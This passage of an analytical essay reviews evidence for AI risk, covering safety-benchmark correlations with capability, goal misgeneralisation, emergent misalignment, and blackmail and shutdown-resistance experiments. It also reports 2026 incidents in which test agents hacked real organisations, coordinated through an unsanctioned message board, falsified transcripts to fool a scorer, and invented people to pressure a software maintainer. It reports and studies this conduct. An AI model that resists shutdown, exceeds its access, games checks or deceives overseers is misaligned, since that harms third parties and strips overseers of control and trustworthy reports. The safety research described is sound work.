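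Yudkowsky was harsher and considered most alignment work pointless or predictable. Predictability is the more useful criticism, because even a careful, easily replicated experiment can teach nothing if both sides expected the result. For example, LeCun would be pleased by a program that learns to steer around vases, but Yudkowsky would not be surprised by it.

General improvements in models may solve some measurable safety problems without work aimed at them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility for many safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

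They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ has

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

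This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
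|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
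| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table are as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. A company could therefore train a larger model, change nothing else and announce that the model had become more truthful and more ethical. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for doing something similar with BBQ, a test of social bias. The company reported scores on one set of BBQ questions as a safety result, although the test's designers meant those questions only as a comparison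 and the scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

How a score can mislead is clearest with calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy that the speech recogniser needed. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, while another is right 95% of the time and always completely certain. Their scores are

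$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

$$0.95 \times (1-1)^2 + 0.05 \times (0-1)^2 = 0.05$$

The second model gets the better Brier score although it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues could find and repair this kind of mistake because somebody had written the measure down.

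### What the correlations can show

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Better models may really hold fewer misconceptions, and a truthful model is useful whatever made it truthful. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since random scores would have one too. The weapons-knowledge benchmark they examined is a knowledge test with the score inverted, so its correlation with capability is about as strong as that of ETHICS, but negative. It is still useful for checking whether somebody has removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

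The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among the best models alone. Researchers testing a safety method can avoid much of the problem by applying it to one model and comparing the scores before and after. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

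Part of the overlap between safety and capability research was there from the beginning. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out that learning from scarce feedback would probably help reinforcement learning even apart from safety, which was a good way to interest machine-learning researchers. By 2024, scalable oversight was one of the areas where Ren and colleagues found it hardest to tell safety research from ordinary capability research.

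Hendrycks, who worked on the study, had also helped create ETHICS, so he was willing to criticize his own benchmark. He and his colleagues are much harder on alignment theory, which they call a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning, though they accept that speculation can identify possible failures. To support this, they give plausible arguments for and against working on most of the areas, then show that the correlations vary from one benchmark to the next. The exercise is a fair warning that plausible arguments can conflict, but Hendrycks wrote both sides, and nobody asked the theorists to predict the correlations in advance.

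Ren and colleagues also advise safety researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will probably solve and to work on those that will remain. This advice is sensible if the trend across 26 models continues in much more capable ones, but Steinhardt had warned about that kind of extrapolation. It also depends on what the benchmark measures. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. A model that meant to deceive its makers would have reason to do well on ETHICS, and would be better able to do so the more capable it was.

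## Experiments that look for the predicted failures

An experimenter can create the conditions that should produce a predicted failure and compare the result with what happens without them, instead of scoring many models on a benchmark. Since 2021 researchers have done this for several of the failures in the case for AI risk, and they have also found one that the theory had not predicted.

### A wrong goal, competently pursued

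Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the best-known prediction of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper that MIRI supported. Like LeCun, they pointed out that a finished network no longer uses its training objective. Whatever guides the network instead only has to give good results on the training examples, so it could be something its makers never intended.

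They imagined a program that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The programmer rewards it for reaching a door, but another rule would give exactly the same score in these mazes:

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ for reaching a door} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ for reaching something red}$$

If researchers then put the program in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might go to a door, or it might find its way skilfully to a red object. Researchers now call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, because the program's skill has carried over to the new maze but its goal has not. A program that is good at reaching the wrong thing could do a great deal of harm, much more than one that only gets lost.

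Much of the paper discusses the more speculative possibility that training might produce a network that itself searches through plans and scores them against an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues called this mesa-optimisation and warned that behaviour alone doesn't reveal it, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

The simpler prediction could be tested in CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen before. The agent starts at the far left of each level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to a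 random place the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, as a baseline. Their trained agents touched the real coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

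In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only ever moved or jumped to the right. The difference is too large to be chance over so many levels, but the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and so survived longer. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Two of the team worked for a company, Aligned AI, whose own algorithm raised the figure to 71.70% after a person had picked the correct goal from two pictures. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can check the original failure more easily than the improvement.

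The agents might also have learned to head for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different wrong targets. This fits Pope and Belrose's suspicion that "goal" is our name for a pattern in behaviour better than it fits the idea that a system stores a single goal in one place.

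To make "pursuing the wrong goal" more than an impression, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path $\tau$. On one, an agent is heading for some target, and on the other, a fixed set of responses happens to produce the path. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

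In a small grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a program walking to the target's old position was an agent, and about 7% for a program that got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but it shows that researchers can define a word like "goal" precisely enough for claims about it to be shown wrong.

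### What CoinRun does and does not confirm

A skeptic's strongest alternative reading of CoinRun is that the agents' failure was an ordinary case of distributional shift, because "get the coin" and "go right" described the task equally well in every training level. Langosco and colleagues would largely agree, since they describe goal misgeneralisation as one form of that problem. Their experiment also shows that an agent can fail in this way while keeping its skills.

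Skeptics can also point out that the failure took little to repair. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents got much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But the experimenters knew what to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to run to the top right corner of a maze, where the cheese had always been. The researchers had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area in training before the mouse stopped relying on the corner.

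So the 2019 prediction came true in its simpler form, in small networks playing simple games. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Their agents did not deceive anyone or resist correction, and the experiment has no bearing on the power-seeking theorem. The researchers also looked for environments where the failure would occur, so their results show that it is possible but not how common it is.

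### Model organisms

Safety researchers use the term "model organism" for an AI model they have deliberately given a suspected failure. The term comes from biology, where researchers study species such as fruit flies because they are cheap, breed quickly and share much of their biology with animals that are harder to study. Safety researchers choose a failure, train one model in a way that should produce it, and train a second model identically except for the suspected cause. If only the first model fails, they can look inside it for traces of the failure and test fixes.

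Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* lists the questions this method is meant to answer, including whether researchers can produce misalignment and how much effort it takes. If it takes very little, we should expect misalignment to occur outside the laboratory too. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, values model organisms because they let researchers try something, see it fail and try again. Aaronson had said that deep learning progressed through this kind of trial and error but that alignment could not.

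A fix for a planted failure may not work on one that arises on its own, a limit the method shares with the auditing contest that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. A model organism built from a weak model also can't show what a much stronger model would do. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

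### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues made a model organism by fine-tuning well-behaved chat models (giving them a further, shorter round of training) on answers containing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise disturbing answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download.

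Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so extra training on code does not explain the finding. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change either. The difference between them and the models that did change seems to come from what the training examples implied about the character of whoever was answering, since both groups were trained on insecure code.

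The older theory had not predicted this specific result. Neither Yudkowsky's argument about badly specified goals nor instrumental convergence implies that training a chatbot on carelessly written code would make it hostile when discussing unrelated subjects.

Later work using sparse autoencoders suggests a mechanism. These programs rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it pushed the original model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening single features made models that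 had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

If this is right, fine-tuning on bad code mainly makes a model imitate a kind of character that already appeared in the human writing it was trained on. That gives some support to the claim by Barnett and his co-authors that the misconduct of current models looks human rather than alien. It is less reassuring about developers' ability to control their models, because they could trigger such a change unintentionally and would miss it if they tested only the skill they had trained.

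### How large is the effect?

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates for three model organisms trained on medicine, finance and sport, based on 1,344 answers from each. For comparison, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from ETH Zurich, fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless material.

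| Subject of the extra training | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|
| Medicine (model organism) | 26.8% |
| Finance (model organism) | 34.5% |
| Sport (model organism) | 27.3% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences (harmless) | 5.88% |
| Scatological themes (harmless) | 4.52% |

The two sets of figures come from experiments with different questions and scoring, so subtracting one from the other would not reliably estimate the true effect. But the results of the harmless training show that a rate of 5% may mean only that any strange fine-tuning undoes some of a model's earlier safety training.

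Scoring is another source of uncertainty. Researchers usually have a language model judge the answers, and Gupta and colleagues found that the rate for identical answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how they treated scores exactly at the cut-off. For example, if a judge gives three out of ten answers a score of exactly 30, changing the rule from "below 30" to "30 and below" changes the rate by thirty percentage points.

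*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is real but much more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. When the experimenters evened out a superficial difference in the training data without changing its meaning, the models no longer realigned so quickly, and the experimenters could repeatedly misalign and realign them.

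Some recent studies have better controls. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version with no extra training, in which the experimenters put eight bad examples into the prompt, presenting the same text either as demonstrations or as documents. For financial examples, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.7% after documents; for sport, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%. Because the wording was identical, harmful content alone can't explain the difference. The original experiments used one set of eight examples, so the team drew ten fresh sets for each subject and found the same pattern.

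*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) replaces the single misalignment rate with a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately and compares each with the model before fine-tuning and with harmless controls. It also tests general ability, because a model that has become confused can look malicious. Models with similar overall rates had quite different problems, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

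### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested whether ordinary models, which had not been trained on bad examples, would do harm when something stood in the way of their goals. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and itself, into simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model finds emails showing that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair.

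*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use, but it wrote this before the incidents of summer 2026.

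In the most informative comparison, Anthropic removed the conflict over goals by giving the model no explicit goal and telling it that its replacement would have the same priorities. The only threat left was the replacement itself, yet most models still produced blackmail. This looks like evidence of self-preservation, although the models' written reasoning was less clear. Some distrusted the claim about the new model's priorities, and some assumed that their own removal must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Its summary makes the stronger claim that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning".

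Critics called the scenario contrived because it closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that Anthropic acknowledges this in its supplementary material. They conclude that the study shows models can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in less artificial circumstances.

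That seems right, though a contrived test can still be worth running. Engineers crash cars into concrete blocks to learn what happens in a collision, not how often drivers hit concrete blocks. If companies give models access to email in millions of offices, a few models will eventually come across something like the scenario. Estimating the danger also requires knowing how often such situations arise, which Anthropic's study did not measure.

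### Lessons from the apes

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and write that they want better evidence because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They criticize research on "scheming", by which they mean AI that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

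A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers lived with her, hoped she would succeed and wrote down the most impressive things she did. Herbert Terrace, a Columbia psychologist who had shared their hopes, instead recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published his findings, the funding stopped.

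Summerfield and colleagues compare the water bird anecdote to a widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which could not do so itself. Nobody has published the full prompts and transcript, so readers cannot tell how much help the model had.

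Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies compare models with perfect behaviour instead of a proper control. One study reported that models cheated at chess by altering the record of the board. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to alter the record in 74% of games. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they may just be bad moves.

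Weak hypotheses make this worse. If experimenters tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between the two. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming experiments also give the model two conflicting instructions, and that the wavering looks dangerous only because of the menacing story around them. Unless researchers say in advance what scheming would look like and how it would differ from following muddled instructions, they can't use the experiment to tell the two apart.

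The last complaint is about mental vocabulary, as when Anthropic described models as "willing" to cause harm in pursuit of "their goals". An actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone offstage, and Summerfield and colleagues think that a model given a part in a story may similarly act out harm without being likely to cause it outside the story. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about reports of models evading training or monitoring. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, they suggest that this behavior may partly reflect models playing up to what researchers expect.

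The comparison with actors is weaker for models that can take real actions. An actor's gun fires blanks, but a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends a real threat, and its sincerity makes no difference to the victim. Knowing why a model behaved as it did is still important for predicting where it will do so again, but it matters less for deciding whether to connect the model to the email account.

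Summerfield and colleagues also respond to the argument that one striking example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They say that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern tells us which. They concede that their analogy between AI and chimpanzees fails in one respect, since chimpanzees don't become more capable every few months, and that a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful. They also praise some of the research, including the work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing how far the effect spread.

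### The shutdown test

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much the wording of an experiment can matter. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Newspapers and other researchers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

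A team at Google DeepMind then read the reasoning that its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote during the test. The model often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and most players would assume the real challenge was to get around the voice. When the team told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the team removed the conflict by asking for a shutdown only after the problems were finished, the models complied every time.

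The Palisade team's full results, published in a journal the next year as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), cover more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They confirmed that the strength, clarity and position of the shutdown instruction affected how models behaved. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the general instructions that come before a conversation, which is the opposite of what developers would want. Even when explicitly told not to, some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, though that was the highest rate and rates differed widely between models.

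With better instructions, the experiment was therefore no longer evidence of a general urge to survive, and a member of the Palisade team said that they had never claimed one. They and the DeepMind investigators agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But the Palisade researcher objected that the clearer instruction had not worked on every model, and that a long enough search will find a wording that removes almost any behaviour. By the same logic, it matters how hard an experimenter searched for a wording that produces the behaviour. Palisade had found one on about the second attempt, but readers of the result had no way of knowing that.

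A deeper disagreement remained about what the result means for instrumental convergence. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist being turned off even without a wish to survive. On this view, the objection that the model "was only trying to complete the task" describes the failure that the theory predicted. One defender of the theory thought it would be surprising if models behaved otherwise.

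The DeepMind investigators replied that a model that adopts whatever goal its instructions give it is very different from one with a lasting goal of its own. If one sentence about priorities is enough to make a model accept shutdown, people can control it by saying what they want. The defender answered that nobody can list in advance every harmful shortcut a model might find useful. Russell and LeCun had essentially the same argument about penalties for the coffee robot, but now the two sides could propose experiments. For instance, they could give a model one general instruction to respect its users' intentions, without mentioning shutdown, and see whether it still resisted shutdown.

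### Matching the claim to the evidence

In a 2026 ICML paper, Gupta and colleagues tried to turn such lessons into a standard. They distinguish three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim is that a model does a certain thing at a certain rate in a given test. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic use, such as misleading actual people. A causal claim is that a particular factor in the training, the prompt or the network produces the behaviour. To support a causal claim, researchers must change that factor and rule out other explanations.

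They think researchers often have evidence for a behavioural claim but describe it in words, such as "deception" and "self-preservation", that readers take as a causal claim. The first version of the shutdown test gave evidence that certain models disabled a script in a certain situation, but not that they were trying to survive. Vetter and colleagues' work on persona features comes closer to supporting a causal claim, because when they changed the features, the behaviour changed in both directions.

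Gupta and colleagues also used honest text as a control to test two probes built by other researchers. Probes are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. Both often raised false alarms, for example when a model was being openly sarcastic or was translating somebody else's lie. They were apparently responding to the subject of deception rather than to deception itself. Gupta and colleagues also found that 18% of the scenarios in a published benchmark lacked the facts needed to say what a truthful answer would be, although the benchmark had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges.

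People worried about catastrophe may object that tobacco and oil companies also called for more evidence, and used the delay to avoid regulation. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting. They ask only that researchers not describe such evidence as strong. This leaves open how much evidence is enough to restrict a model's release. No experiment can settle that question, because the answer depends on how harmful a mistake in either direction would be.

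### Whether outsiders can repeat the work

The CoinRun experiment is straightforward to replicate, since Langosco and colleagues released their code and at least two other groups have repeated the main finding. Experiments on the most capable commercial models are harder to replicate because outsiders can send the models text and read the replies but can't inspect the weights.

Universities can still run tests of behaviour. The DeepMind team could run the shutdown test on OpenAI's models without OpenAI's help, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has described a participant's attempt to replicate it in a one-week project. University researchers have also made new claims of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human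 patterns of behaviour, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". Summerfield and colleagues would presumably want that phrase defined.

Explaining the behaviour of a closed model is much harder. Finding the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o required access to the model's internal activity and training text, which OpenAI does not share. Vetter and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, could do similar work only by switching to open-weight models and a public collection of training text. Their results agree with those from GPT-4o, which makes the explanation more believable, but they do not replicate the finding on the same system. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that the test questions may have been in open-weight models' original training data, and Llama 3.1-8B, the open-weight model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, is tiny by commercial standards.

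A company can also change or withdraw a closed model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. A university group can show that a mechanism exists in models whose internals it can inspect, but it must rely on the company, or on an auditor the company lets in, to find out whether the same mechanism operates in the model people use.

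## What incidents with real AI agents show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) broke into the computers of real organisations during routine tests. The testers had not asked for this and were trying to measure something else, whereas critics of the blackmail and shutdown experiments could say that researchers had written a villain's role for the model to play. Some of Gates's interviewees had said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems, and Barnett and his co-authors had asked for evidence that people can observe now. The incidents partly meet both requests.

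### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had turned off some of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

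Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found one another through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

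Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag.

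OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions, but METR describes their aims differently. METR used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
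| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but the labels suggest that OpenAI's description is incomplete rather than wrong.

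The transcripts show that the agents often knew their actions were out of bounds, although an early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered them cheating. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part, but METR found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. This supports Soares's warning that a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence of how it will behave.

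### Break-ins during other tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet.

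The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package and wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

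Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had criticised weak evidence of scheming. In late July, AISI had an incident of its own while running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs (8%). The table is based on the report's figures.

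| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

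### Proxy goals and the search for access

The deductive argument for AI risk predicts that a capable machine will pursue the measure of success it was given instead of what its makers wanted. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit particular flaws, but the agents pursued a passing score.

The agents also planned around a scorer that they had only read about, and they reasoned about their scores much as Omohundro's chess robot reasons about its games. One abandoned a plan to tamper with the scoring because it put the risk of spoiling its own task above 10% and thought the plan would help in fewer than 5% of cases. LeCun's point that a finished network no longer uses its training objective still describes how these networks work, and it is why Turner came to think that his theorems have little bearing on trained networks. But a trained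 model can evidently behave like a planner with a goal when somebody gives it a task, whether or not anything inside it resembles a utility function.

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents with very different goals will all acquire access and resources. The agents on the message board did so on a large scale, but most of them ran on the same model and all of them were after a passing score. OpenAI's review of earlier training provides a better test, because it describes agents whose tasks had little in common and who each responded to an obstacle by seeking access that nobody had given them. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet whose source files it could not reach, and it tried to break through to the internet. Another needed a file about proteins and searched for it with a stranger's login token. A third had to make a social media post show a particular time, and it took administrator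 control of its machine to change the time.

The agents in these incidents sought whatever might help with the job, which partly matches what Omohundro and Bostrom expected. Thorstad objected that an agent may seek some power but far less than it would need to disempower humanity, and nothing in the incidents refutes this.

Their behaviour fits the prediction of self-preservation less well. Agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that could end their runs or ruin their tasks, so that others would learn about the scorer. One agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another had a large budget left but decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

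Omohundro's argument can explain part of this. His robot resists being switched off because it expects to win more games if it stays on, and an agent that is sure to fail has no such reason to protect itself. The argument does not explain why an agent would help others when their scores do not count towards its own. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to situations without the tool. If so, the closest parallel is CoinRun, where agents kept running to the right even after the coin had been moved. The older texts mostly describe a single machine guarding its own goal, and they did not lead anyone to expect hundreds of agents sacrificing their scores for one another.

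### Concealment and lasting goals

At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% succeeded in small tests, making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In every case METR saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They rarely wrote about hiding from humans, although some gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions when submitting them to Hugging Face.

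Yudkowsky and colleagues had predicted that an unsafe machine would imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to stop. The agents on the message board instead wrote out their plans to cheat in reasoning that OpenAI could read. Their behaviour is much closer to what Aaronson expected, that researchers would see clumsy deception long before they saw skilful deception. However, we should expect the same evidence if skilful deception exists and investigators have missed it. METR says its searches could have overlooked stronger examples.

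AISI's case is better evidence of deception aimed at people, because the agent invented identities to influence a real maintainer and changed its story when confronted. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI calls this a kind of goal-directed deception that had been "largely theoretical" until recently. The agent was still trying to solve its assigned challenge, so the case shows deception used to complete a task rather than to pursue a hidden aim.

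None of the investigations found a goal that a model had acquired in training and kept across tasks. Some projects outlasted the agents that began them. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time, and at AISI later agents used accounts left by an earlier one. But a project can continue without any agent having a long-term goal, as long as each new agent finds the old notes useful for its own task.

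Barak and Edelman held that an AI takeover requires systems with long-term goals of their own. The incidents do not show that such systems exist, but they weaken one reason for thinking them a remote prospect. Barak and Edelman had doubted that training could produce systems able to carry out long plans, yet some of OpenAI's agents worked for days, dividing up the labour and recovering from failures.

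### Faulty tests

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told that everything they could reach was part of an exercise, and a human security tester given the same instructions might have attacked the same systems, at least at first. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

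Faulty tasks also contributed at OpenAI. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

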